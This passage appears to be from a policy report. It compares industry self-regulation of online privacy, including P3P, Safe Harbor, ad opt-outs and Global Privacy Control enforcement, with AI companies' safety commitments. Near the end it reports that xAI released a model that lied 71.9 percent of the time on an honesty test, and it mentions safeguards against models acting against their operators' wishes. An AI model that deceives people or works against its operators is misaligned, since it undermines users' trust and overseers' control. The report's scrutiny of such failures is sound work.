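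Siona Listokin, a public policy scholar at George Mason University, studied which websites join industry privacy programmes and whether joining makes a difference. She found that sites with more traffic were more likely to join, which does not fit the simplest account of adverse selection, in which obscure and dubious sites are the most eager to join. But belonging to a trade association such as the Digital Advertising Alliance, which runs AdChoices, had no effect on a site's privacy and security performance. Because she examined trade associations separately from certifiers such as TRUSTe, this finding is stronger evidence against trade associations than against seals.

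The accounting researchers Karim Jamal, Michael Maier and Shyam Sunder produced perhaps the best evidence for defenders of self-regulation. They registered at popular shopping sites, tracked the email they received, and compared American sites with British ones, which had to obey European privacy law. In their 2005 study, British sites were no better than American ones at describing their practices or respecting customers' choices. In each country, a small number of sites ignored those choices and sent most of the unwanted email.

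Their result suggests that companies can behave about as well without a privacy law as with one, at least where the law is weakly enforced. But unwanted email is unusually easy to notice, and anyone can trace it by giving each site a different address. The result therefore fits the idea that companies keep promises that outsiders can check, but it is little evidence of whether they keep promises about tracking.

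### P3P

The World Wide Web Consortium, the main standards body for the web, published P3P in 2002 so that browsers could compare a site's privacy policy with the user's preferences. A site wrote a full policy in computer-readable form and could also send a compact policy, a summary made up of short codes, with each cookie. For example, TEL meant the site used the data for telemarketing, and NID meant it collected nothing that could identify the visitor.

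Microsoft gave websites a strong reason to send these codes. By default, versions 6 to 8 of Internet Explorer rejected any third-party cookie that came without a compact policy or with one that described objectionable practices. But the browser could not check whether the codes were true, and it ignored any it did not recognise. In 2009 Facebook's entire compact policy was the word HONK. In 2010 Amazon's was AMZN, and Internet Explorer accepted Amazon's cookies.

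*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) measured how common such policies were. Lorrie Cranor, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had chaired the group that wrote the P3P standard. The researchers collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and checked them for invalid, missing and contradictory codes. They found at least one error on 11,176 sites, or 34 percent. Tripod, a web-hosting company, accounted for 2,575 of the faulty policies, and counting by domain instead of by site lowers the error rate to 24 percent. Internet Explorer's default settings would have let through about 98 percent of the faulty policies.

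Some errors were innocent, such as typing OPT for OTP. Others were copied. Microsoft's support website recommended a faulty policy to stop Internet Explorer from blocking cookies in certain cases, and 2,756 sites used it. Another 4,360 sites used a policy from a blog post that promised cookies would work under any privacy setting. That policy contained no formal error, so the 34 percent does not include these sites. But when Leon and colleagues examined 30 of them, they could find no written privacy policy on 15, and the policies on the other 15 did not match the codes.

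TRUSTe's seal made no visible difference. Among its certified sites, 391 sent compact policies and 134 of those had errors, again 34 percent.

Leon and colleagues expected errors to become rarer if Internet Explorer rejected faulty codes. That would have stopped Facebook from sending HONK, but a site could still have sent well-formed but false codes, because P3P let software check what a company claimed without helping anyone see what the company did.

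### Safe Harbor and its successors

European law generally prohibits companies from sending personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. To qualify for the Safe Harbor exception, an American company only had to declare to the US Commerce Department every year that it followed seven privacy principles, and nobody inspected the company first.

Connolly (2008) audited the scheme for Galexia, an Australian consultancy, in *The US Safe Harbor*. The official list had 1,597 entries, but only 1,109 companies remained after he removed duplicates, lapsed members and a few irrelevant entries. He then checked basics, such as whether a company had a privacy policy that people could read, and only one of the seven principles, which required companies to give people an independent way to pursue complaints. Only 348 companies passed. Some of those that failed had chosen an arbitration service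 that charged at least $120 an hour for a minimum of four hours, plus a $950 fee, so a complaint would have cost at least $1,430.

Connolly failed any company whose privacy policy could be read only with a password or by special request. This was harsh on firms that received only their own European employees' records, since they could reasonably post the policy on an internal website. But even without the public access requirement, only about 500 companies would have passed, less than half of the current members.

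He also found 206 companies that claimed to belong to Safe Harbor when they did not. More than half of these claims had been false for over a year. Anyone could check a claim against the public list, yet 36 of the companies also had a certificate from TRUSTe's Safe Harbor programme or a similar scheme.

The FTC then obtained orders against six companies that still claimed membership after letting it lapse, according to Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified*. In a follow-up, Galexia (2013) found some improvement but still many false claims. At about the same time, the European Commission estimated that roughly 10 percent of companies claiming membership did so falsely, as IAPP's *The Plain Truth About Safe Harbor* recounts.

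American surveillance, rather than these failures, ended the scheme. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of that surveillance. In October 2015, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the decision on which Safe Harbor rested. The court objected mainly to American authorities' broad access to the data and to Europeans' lack of any legal remedy, problems that no company could fix by keeping its promises. It did not reject self-certification itself, but held that such a system needs effective ways to detect and punish violations.

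A replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted from 2016 until the same court annulled it in 2020. The current version, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, also relies on companies certifying themselves. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*), and an appeal is pending.

The framework also faces a dispute over the independence of the FTC, which enforces it. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. EU law requires independent oversight of data protection, and the European Commission's decision approving the framework relies on the FTC 259 times, according to noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). Schrems, who founded noyb, wants the Commission to withdraw the decision, but American and European officials said in November that the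 ruling does not threaten the framework, which by then had more than 3,700 participants (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026). The litigation concerns surveillance and the independence of American authorities, so even a final victory for the framework would not establish whether participating companies do what they certify.

### The advertising industry's opt-out pages

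The Network Advertising Initiative and later the Digital Advertising Alliance set up web pages where people could refuse targeted ads from many companies at once. These pages stored an opt-out cookie from each company in the person's browser. Anyone who later deleted all their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted the opt-outs.

In 2011 Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford University, tested 64 members of the Network Advertising Initiative by recording their cookies before and after he opted out. Tracking cookies from 33 of them remained. Most of these companies had broken no promise, because the initiative's code required them to stop targeting ads by browsing history but let them keep collecting it. But at least eight had promised in their own privacy policies to stop tracking people who opted out. Mayer needed only a browser and some software to discover these broken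 promises, which the initiative's own enforcement had not stopped.

For *Why Johnny Can't Opt Out*, first published in 2011, researchers at Carnegie Mellon watched 45 people each set up one of nine privacy tools, including the industry's opt-out pages. They found serious problems with all nine. Many participants believed they had blocked targeted ads when they had not set up the tool correctly. The opt-out pages listed advertising companies that most people had never heard of. With about five people per tool, the study was too small to measure how common these faults were. A related Carnegie Mellon test the next year was more favourable to the industry. It found that opt-out cookies did reduce targeted text ads when set correctly.

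Outsiders cannot directly see what an advertising company does with its records, so Liu, Iqbal and Saxena (2022), in *Opted Out, Yet Tracked*, inferred it from advertisers' bids. They created 16 artificial users with different interests and compared the bids for showing them ads before and after they opted out. If an advertiser stops using a person's history, its bids should change. The researchers concluded that the Network Advertising Initiative's opt-out was ineffective, and that many advertisers also ignored refusals that European and Californian law required them to respect.

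This method is indirect. Liu and colleagues treated bids as unchanged unless the difference was statistically significant after a strict correction for testing 16 users. The test could miss a real but modest change, so some advertisers may have complied without being detected. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which only 11 percent of people understood what the initiative's opt-out did, which suggests that even an opt-out that worked as described would have disappointed most people who used it.

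### Certifiers approved under the children's privacy law

Certifiers have an official role under the children's privacy law, because companies that follow their FTC-approved guidelines count as complying with it. Certifiers must review their members every year. Seven had approval in 2017, according to Kelley Drye's *Privacy Certification Program Settles COPPA Violations with NYAG*. They still earned their fees from the companies they reviewed.

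One of them, TRUSTe, agreed in April 2017 to pay $100,000 to settle allegations by New York's attorney general about its work for 32 customers. The attorney general alleged that, for many customers, TRUSTe had left most or all of the children's pages out of its scans for illegal tracking (Hunton, 2017). In some cases it had allegedly found tracking and not told the customer, or had accepted the customer's assurance that the tracking was legal.

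TRUSTe's certificate could still protect a company from penalties. New York had earlier found illegal tracking on children's websites run by Viacom, Mattel, JumpStart and Hasbro. The first three paid a total of $835,000, while Hasbro, which TRUSTe had certified, paid nothing, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications*. If the checks are poor, this legal protection makes adverse selection more likely, because the certificate is most valuable to a company that expects to break the rules.

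Irwin Reyes and colleagues (2018) tested children's apps on a much larger scale in *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*. They ran 5,855 free Android apps on phones that recorded what data each app read and where it sent it. Software tapped the screens at random, so no parent could have given the consent the law requires. More than half of the apps appeared to violate the law, often through other companies' advertising or analytics code. More than 200 of the apps came from developers with an approved certificate, and these were no better on the whole.

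The researchers did not choose which developers sought certificates or which apps the certificates covered, so they could not show that certification had no effect. They also called the violations "potential" because some data has permitted uses that network traffic cannot reveal. Still, outsiders using automated tests found the kind of behavior that the certifiers were supposed to look for.

In January 2021, FTC staff warned Aristotle International, a certifier the FTC had approved in 2012, that it might not be monitoring its members properly. Aristotle withdrew, and in August the FTC announced its removal from the approved list, the first time a certifier had lost its place. The removal mattered because Aristotle's members also lost their legal protection. But it came about twenty years after the FTC first approved certifiers, so a certifier could reasonably have thought removal was unlikely.

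Legal approval did not solve the problem of certifiers being paid by the companies they checked. The FTC approved the certifiers' rules in advance, but for years it did little to check how well they applied them. An experiment with pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests what might work better. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors routinely reported illegal emissions as legal. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly chose about half of 473 factories and assigned them auditors. A common fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories polluted less.

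The researchers changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the method of payment and how much from the repeated measurements. The FTC has adopted neither for children's privacy. Its 2025 rule amendments made certifiers easier to check by requiring them to publish lists of their members and report more about their reviews, but companies can still choose and pay their own certifier.

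## One opt-out signal without a law and with one

The advertising industry's opt-out pages stored each refusal in a cookie, so clearing cookies erased the refusal. A browser can avoid this problem by sending the refusal with every page request. Do Not Track, which dates from 2009, told websites this way that the user did not want to be tracked, but no American law required them to obey it. Global Privacy Control, which followed in 2020, sends a similar message, and some American states require companies to obey it.

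Both signals rely on the company that receives them to stop tracking, and neither blocks it directly. Comparing them therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the law, although other things also changed between the two.

### How Do Not Track began

In 2007 consumer and privacy groups asked the FTC for a national Do Not Track list, modelled on the Do Not Call list. Two privacy advocates, Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm, then turned the idea into an add-on for the Firefox browser. A browser sends a few lines of technical information, called headers, with every request for a page, picture or ad. The add-on inserted one more header, a request not to track the user.

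The FTC backed the idea in 2010 and recommended a browser setting that would let people state a single, lasting preference about targeted ads, according to Zimmeck's short history of the signal. Microsoft and other browser makers added the setting. Companies, researchers and consumer groups began meeting at the World Wide Web Consortium, which had earlier published P3P, to agree on what a website should do when it received the signal.

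Privacy groups and advertising companies disagreed mainly about what counted as tracking. Privacy groups wanted companies to stop collecting browsing records, while many advertising companies were willing only to stop using the records to choose ads. The Network Advertising Initiative's opt-out likewise let companies keep collecting the records as long as they didn't use them to choose ads.

In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance agreed with the US government that its members would honour the signal if users had chosen to send it. The FTC reported that year that the industry had made significant progress but had more to do.

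### Microsoft's default setting

A few months later Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertising companies objected that the choice belonged to the user, not the browser maker. The Digital Advertising Alliance told its members that they did not have to honour a signal that a browser sent automatically. Mozilla agreed that users should decide and left the signal off by default in Firefox. Roy Fielding, an editor of the draft standard, changed Apache, a widely used program for running websites, to ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. Apache's developers reversed the change within weeks.

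The objection had some merit. If every copy of a popular browser sends the same signal, a website learns little about what any one user wants. But the default would also have made the industry's promise more expensive to keep. So few people had opted out through the alliance's AdChoices programme that honouring their refusals cost the industry almost nothing. If a fifth of ad impressions had gone to people whose browsers sent the signal, the same loss per ad would have cost the industry about 10 percent of its revenue.

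The default was probably not the only obstacle. Most advertising companies ignored the signal even from Firefox users, who had to turn it on themselves. The industry still didn't honour it after Microsoft stopped sending it by default in 2015.

The Digital Advertising Alliance left the standards talks in 2013, and the working group closed in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work. Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?*, note that the draft standard left companies and regulators to define tracking. Advertising companies could then say they ignored the signal because nobody agreed on its meaning and no law required them to obey it. Browser makers have been removing the setting, and Mozilla now directs Firefox users to Global Privacy Control instead.

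California passed a law about Do Not Track in 2013, but it required websites only to disclose how they responded to the signal. Most added a sentence to their privacy policies saying that they did not respond to it. This complied with the law and deceived no one, so the FTC's rule against deception did not protect users either.

### What Global Privacy Control requires

Global Privacy Control works in roughly the following way in California:

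1. The user turns on the setting in a browser such as Firefox, or installs a browser such as Brave or DuckDuckGo that has it on already.
2. The browser adds the header "Sec-GPC: 1" to every request. It also sets a value that software on the page can read, which is faster than waiting for the website's computers to pass the header on.
3. The website must treat the signal as a legal request to stop selling or sharing the person's data. The request covers that browser or device and any profile linked to it, even one without a name. If the company knows who the person is, the request covers everything it holds about them.
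4. The website must make sure that the refusal also governs data it sends to advertising companies, including data that passes directly between the companies' computers, where the browser cannot see it.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) contains the California rules in the third step, alongside draft amendments. A website may not demand more information before it acts on the signal. The signal overrides any permission the person earlier gave that website to sell their data, though the website may point out the conflict.

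California defines these terms broadly. A company sells data if it gives the data to another company for money or anything else of value. A website that lets an analytics company see visitors' internet addresses in return for free statistics is selling data. Sharing means giving data to another company so that it can target ads based on what people do across different businesses' sites. A camping shop that receives the signal can still record that a visitor looked at tents, but it cannot pass this on to an advertising network to show the visitor tent ads on a newspaper's site.

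The law covers any company that has yearly revenue of roughly $25 million or more, that buys, sells or shares the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or that earns at least half its revenue from such data. It lets a website keep sending data to a service provider if the provider promises by contract to use the data only on the website's behalf.

California has required companies to obey Global Privacy Control since January 2021. According to Zimmeck and colleagues, Colorado followed in 2024, Connecticut and New Jersey in 2025, and Oregon in January 2026. A website can post a file to declare that it respects the signal, as the *New York Times* does, but the file does not prove that the site complies.

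### How many websites comply

Outsiders cannot see a company's data sales, so researchers mostly examine codes that the advertising industry created to pass on people's choices. The Interactive Advertising Bureau introduced a four-character code for California in 2019. The third character is N if the visitor has not opted out and Y if they have. When Global Privacy Control is on, a website that showed 1YNN should switch to 1YYN.

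Charatan and Birrell (2023), in *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back*, looked for this switch on 25,000 popular websites. They visited each site every month from November 2022 to November 2023, once with the signal off and once with it on. The number of sites that switched from N to Y rose from 235 to 814, while the number that stayed at N fell from 1,173 to 778. The share of these sites that registered the opt-out thus rose from 17 percent to 51 percent.

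Some of the sites that left the non-compliant group may have stopped displaying a code. More than nine in ten of the 25,000 sites displayed no code at the end of the study. Charatan and Birrell think these sites probably ignored the signal, but the law did not cover all of them, and some may have honoured it in another way. A site can also switch its code to Y and continue selling data.

Most of the improvement came by January 2023, when an amended version of California's law took effect. No further jump came in July, when the state began to enforce the amendments. But the number of privacy policies that mentioned such signals did jump that month, and over the year it rose from 257 to 1,350. Some companies evidently responded to enforcement by changing the text of their privacy policies.

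The latest large study suggests that compliance has not improved much since. For *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) crawled 7,896 popular websites from Californian internet addresses between August and November 2025. When the signal was on, 47 percent of the 1,310 sites that used the four-character code registered the opt-out, as did 47 percent of the 1,092 sites that used its replacement, a longer code covering several states. An earlier study, which used a different sample, found 15 percent for the longer code in April 2024.

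Even when a website registered the opt-out, the advertising companies often did not receive it. In the first crawl, 83 percent of these companies never received a code of either kind. With the signal on, most websites loaded fewer files from advertising companies, but almost none stopped loading them. Depending on how the crawler opted out, 29 to 38 percent of sites loaded at least as many tracking pixels (invisible images that report a visit) as before.

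These figures do not measure lawbreaking directly. Some of the advertising companies may have acted as service providers, whose contracts are private, and others may have received the refusal in a format that Aziz and Wilson did not recognise. Unrecognised formats cannot explain much, because only about 15 percent of the advertising companies in the sample tried to read the signal or either code.

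A website might also ignore the signal because it sells no data, but Xian, Tran and colleagues (2025) found some American bank websites that ignored it although they disclosed selling or sharing data. Their paper, *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*, covered the websites of more than 2,000 banks.

Compliance was somewhat better with a related rule that requires most websites that sell data to display an opt-out link, which anyone can check for by looking at the page. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) found that by July 2023, 70 percent of 496 websites that the law probably covered had a link. Fewer than 30 percent of the sites without one claimed that they did not sell data. More than 40 percent of the sites with a link broke the rules on its wording, position or appearance.

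Users are poor at telling whether a website has obeyed their opt-out signal, even when a notice on the site says it has not. Charatan and Birrell had 775 Californians shop on a fake furniture website. Among those who saw a notice in the middle of the page saying that the site had ignored their signal, only 38 percent concluded that it sold their data. When the notice was a line of text at the bottom of the page, 18 percent did.

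### Penalties in California

California can fine a company about $2,700 for each violation, or about $8,000 for each intentional one, so a company with millions of visitors could in theory owe billions of dollars. Actual penalties have been far smaller. In the first public settlement under the law, in August 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million, partly for ignoring Global Privacy Control. Penalties announced in 2026 include these:

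| Month | Company | Penalty | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Disney | $2.75 million | Applied opt-outs only to one device or service |
| May | General Motors | $12.75 million | Sold driving and location data to data brokers |
| October | Lyft | $1.8 million | Offered no way to opt out in its app |
| November | FedEx | $2.975 million | Ignored opt-out signals and denied selling or sharing data |
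| November | Hertz | $1.55 million | Failed to process opt-out signals |

Disney's settlement was the largest under the law when the state announced it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney Hit With Record Fine in California Privacy Settlement* (2026). Disney had honoured Global Privacy Control only on the device that sent it. Someone who sent the signal from a laptop could still have their data sold when they watched Disney's streaming services on a television, even if they used the same account. In *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*, Duball quotes the privacy lawyer Daniel Goldberg as saying that the fine was small compared with the cost of answering the investigation and bringing a company of Disney's size into compliance. Goldberg also partly defended companies, saying that they often build or buy their systems separately and cannot easily link them.

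Disney's revenue was about $94 billion in its 2025 financial year, so it took in the amount of the fine roughly every 15 minutes. But a company deciding whether to obey the law would compare the fine with what it earns by breaking it, and Disney does not publish what it made from data it should not have sold.

General Motors told customers that it did not sell their driving or location data, then made about $20 million by selling such data nationwide, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026). The $12.75 million penalty was smaller, but it covered only Californians, a minority of the drivers involved, so General Motors may have lost money on its sales of Californians' data. The settlement still needed a court's approval when the state announced it, and the case concerned data brokers rather than the browser signal.

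The orders that come with the fines may matter more than the money. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) describes an order requiring Hertz to test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and phones, list its tracking tools, and report how many opt-outs arrive through browser signals. The agency also ordered Filson, a clothing retailer, to stop selling data from people's devices to advertising technology companies, or sharing it with them, until it can certify that it complies. Filson's fine was only $217,987 because it could not afford a larger one, but the order cuts off the revenue that gave it a reason to break the law.

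California has also made detection more likely by employing people who can run the necessary tests. Primal Wijesekera, who helped test thousands of children's apps for the 2018 study, was one of the investigators in the Hertz case and in the Federal Express case, which the California Privacy Protection Agency announced in *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026).

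### How much the law explains

Most companies ignored Do Not Track, while about half of the websites using the industry's codes now register Global Privacy Control. Zimmeck concludes that self-regulation does not work for such signals. He is an editor of the Global Privacy Control standard, so he has some stake in that conclusion. The law was also not the only difference between the two signals.

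Global Privacy Control has a clearer meaning, since state law defines what a company must stop doing. By 2020 Safari and Firefox were also blocking many third-party cookies, so advertisers had less to lose by honouring a signal from Firefox than in 2012. The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users, had made the public more suspicious.

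Complying had also become easier. Many websites now use consent software, some of which can respond to the signal automatically. Aziz and Wilson found the most popular product, OneTrust, on 18 percent of the sites they studied. But websites bought this software largely because of privacy laws in Europe and California, so its effect on compliance is partly due to those laws.

The timing of the improvement is better evidence of the law's effect than the overall difference. Between November 2022 and January 2023, as the amended law took effect, the number of websites that switched their code in response to the signal tripled from 235 to 715. Public opinion and advertising technology do not change that much in two months. A supplier of consent software might have updated hundreds of websites at once, but the amended law would have been an obvious reason to do so. The attorney general had announced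 in 2021 that companies must obey the signal, but few complied because of that announcement alone.

Some companies state in the same privacy policy that they honour Global Privacy Control and do not respond to Do Not Track. This is an even closer comparison, because the company, the year and the public are the same and only Global Privacy Control has legal force.

So far, however, companies have obeyed a signal that few people send. Charatan and Birrell put the number of users at more than 50 million in 2023, and people who used Chrome, the most popular browser, had to install an extension first. Starting in January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act will require browsers to offer the signal as a setting. If many more people use it, obeying the law will cost companies more, and a $3 million fine may no longer be enough to make them comply.

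The number of new users will depend on whether browsers send the signal by default, which is still in dispute. The California act requires browsers to offer the signal but doesn't require them to turn it on. Colorado's rules prohibit a browser that comes with a device from sending it by default, even if the manufacturer advertises the device as protecting privacy. The same browser can qualify for an exception if people install it themselves.

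### The case against law as a remedy

Nearly five years after California required companies to obey the signal, about half of the websites in Aziz and Wilson's sample that used the industry's codes still did not register it. The 2023 amendments also narrowed the state's law by raising one of the thresholds for coverage from 50,000 people's data to 100,000, which spared some smaller businesses the cost of complying. Charatan and Birrell found that about 24 percent of the websites that had offered an opt-out link in November 2022 later offered no way to opt out, and they attribute this mainly to the higher threshold.

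European law is stricter on paper. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Together with an older law on cookies, it generally requires websites to get consent before they track people for advertising. Yet in the studies that Aziz and Wilson review, between 40 and 92 percent of websites set tracking cookies before visitors had agreed. The range is wide because the researchers chose different websites. Many sites also use consent banners that steer people towards accepting, and people grow tired of answering them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed standards that would let browsers answer consent requests for their users.

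The GDPR may also have strengthened the largest tracking companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) examined which outside technology companies more than 27,000 websites used. One week after the law took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer of these companies for European visitors. But they were more likely to keep the big ones, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

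Suppose a newspaper uses Google and four small advertising networks. Each network adds some legal risk, because the newspaper may be responsible if the network misuses its readers' data. Dropping two of the small networks reduces that risk and costs little revenue, while dropping Google would cost a lot. If the newspaper drops the two, fewer companies track its readers, and Google has a larger share of the tracking that remains.

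By the end of 2018, the overall changes had faded as websites added outside companies again, but the effect lasted among advertising companies, which regulators were watching most closely. The early rise in concentration is therefore good evidence of how websites respond when they expect enforcement, but weaker evidence that the law permanently changed the whole market.

Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found that an intermediary in the online travel industry could observe about 12.5 percent fewer consumers after the law took effect. The consumers who remained were easier to follow over time and more valuable to advertisers, which offset part of the loss. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) estimated that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Some of the missing apps might have misused people's data, but others might have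 become useful competitors to the large companies.

These drawbacks are a reason to avoid strict limits on moving data between companies, but they do not show that voluntary limits would be better. Apple's App Tracking Transparency and Google's plan to remove third-party cookies were voluntary measures, and they also risked favouring companies with large amounts of their own data. The draft standard for Global Privacy Control partly addresses this problem. It does not treat two services as one merely because the same company owns both, so a company that moves data from its video service to its advertising network could violate the user's preference. Whether this would also break the law depends on how each state defines selling and sharing.

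## How AI companies have kept their safety promises

Between 2023 and mid-2026, AI companies made many safety promises, mostly without a law to enforce them. Laws on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, arrived only late in this period. The companies promised to test for dangerous abilities before release, to prevent theft of their models and, in some cases, to stop work on a model they could not make safe. As in online privacy, some companies never made the promises, others broke or rewrote them, and others followed the wording but achieved little. Some companies also kept promises that cost them money.

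### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies agreed to eight commitments at the Biden administration's request. The companies included Google, Meta, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models). Eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models, to reward outsiders who reported flaws, and to publish reports on major new models. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

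The White House set up no way of checking compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and applied them to all 16 companies. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every case separately, agreed about three-quarters of the time, and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average score was 52 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

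A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the study measures disclosure and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it in detail. Some signatories hardly develop their own models, so they had few weights to protect.

The high scores also need careful interpretation. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that generate either and passed most of those tests automatically. Every company passed the test on reporting what its models could do, something companies also do to advertise them. The study could not establish which practices companies adopted because of the commitments and which they would have followed anyway.

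Companies could also meet a commitment while doing little to serve its purpose. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, who thought most companies technically met most of the commitments but often carried them out weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The commitment was vague enough that these programmes arguably complied.

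The commitment to test models before release had the same weakness. It set no minimum time or standard for the tests, so OpenAI could keep it and still learn too little about whether a model was safe. The company tested GPT-4o before launching it in 2024, as it had promised, but rushed the tests through in a week. A whistleblower told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

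### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies signed a second set of promises at an AI summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. By the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each was to publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. The companies also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

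Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks when the Seoul summit opened. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies that published one in time for the Paris summit. By early 2026, 12 companies had a framework, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. That leaves about eight of the 20 signatories without one a year after the deadline. France's Mistral and China's Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, were among them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended in July 2026 that both publish a full framework. Their Chinese competitor DeepSeek never signed.

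Elon Musk's company xAI met the deadline with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders. It published the draft in February 2025 and a more complete version six months later, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies, so her examples are a collection of failures rather than a fair sample.

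Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental. It published a brief safety report about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that it had tested the model before release.

Companies that signed the Seoul text agreed to be open about how they carried out their promises, but the text set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. The accusation therefore depends on what the signatories could reasonably have expected. The White House commitments gave the critics a stronger case because companies promised a report for every significant public release, although these commitments also set no deadline. Google's label made little practical difference because people were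 already using the model. A report published a month after release can still inform researchers, but it is too late to influence the decision to release.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could keep control of AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Keeping this promise would leave OpenAI with less computing power to train new models and run its products.

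The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Other people familiar with its work told journalists that it had never received close to 20 percent, and that the company had turned down requests for much less. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other research groups.

OpenAI did not publish figures showing whether it kept the promise, and the wording was open to dispute. The 20 percent referred to computing power secured by mid-2023, so if OpenAI's total then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 percent of it. OpenAI could also have said in 2024 that it had three years left to deliver, though by then there was no team to receive the computers. If the insiders' account is right, this is probably the clearest case of a major AI company breaking an expensive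 safety promise while the promise was still in force. Outsiders learned of it only because people left the company and talked about it.

### Companies as judges of their own rules

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually clear rule. The company would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it appears to believe. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for programming. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model is more dangerous, not less, when it can carry out tasks on its own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. xAI had made its rule easy to check by giving a number, and outsiders noticed the breach quickly, but nobody could make the company withdraw the model.

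In other cases, the dispute is over what a rule means. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for hacking ability. Its framework appeared to require protection against a model with that rating acting against its operators' wishes. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way of measuring. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the wording.

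In the same month, Google updated Deep Think, a version of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework required new risk tests when performance improved materially, but the company pointed to its tests of the older model. When the Midas Project asked again, Google said that it had done further tests and found the model safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a report on that model, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on it. Google may have done everything its framework required, but for that week users had no evidence beyond the company's own statement.

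Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls under its safety framework, which it logs on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had completed one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk at most. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The company deserves credit for disclosing lapses that outsiders could not easily have discovered, although lapses of this kind are also easy to admit.

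### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set "if-then" rules. For example, if a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, which included filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft. ASL-4 and higher levels were to follow for more dangerous models.

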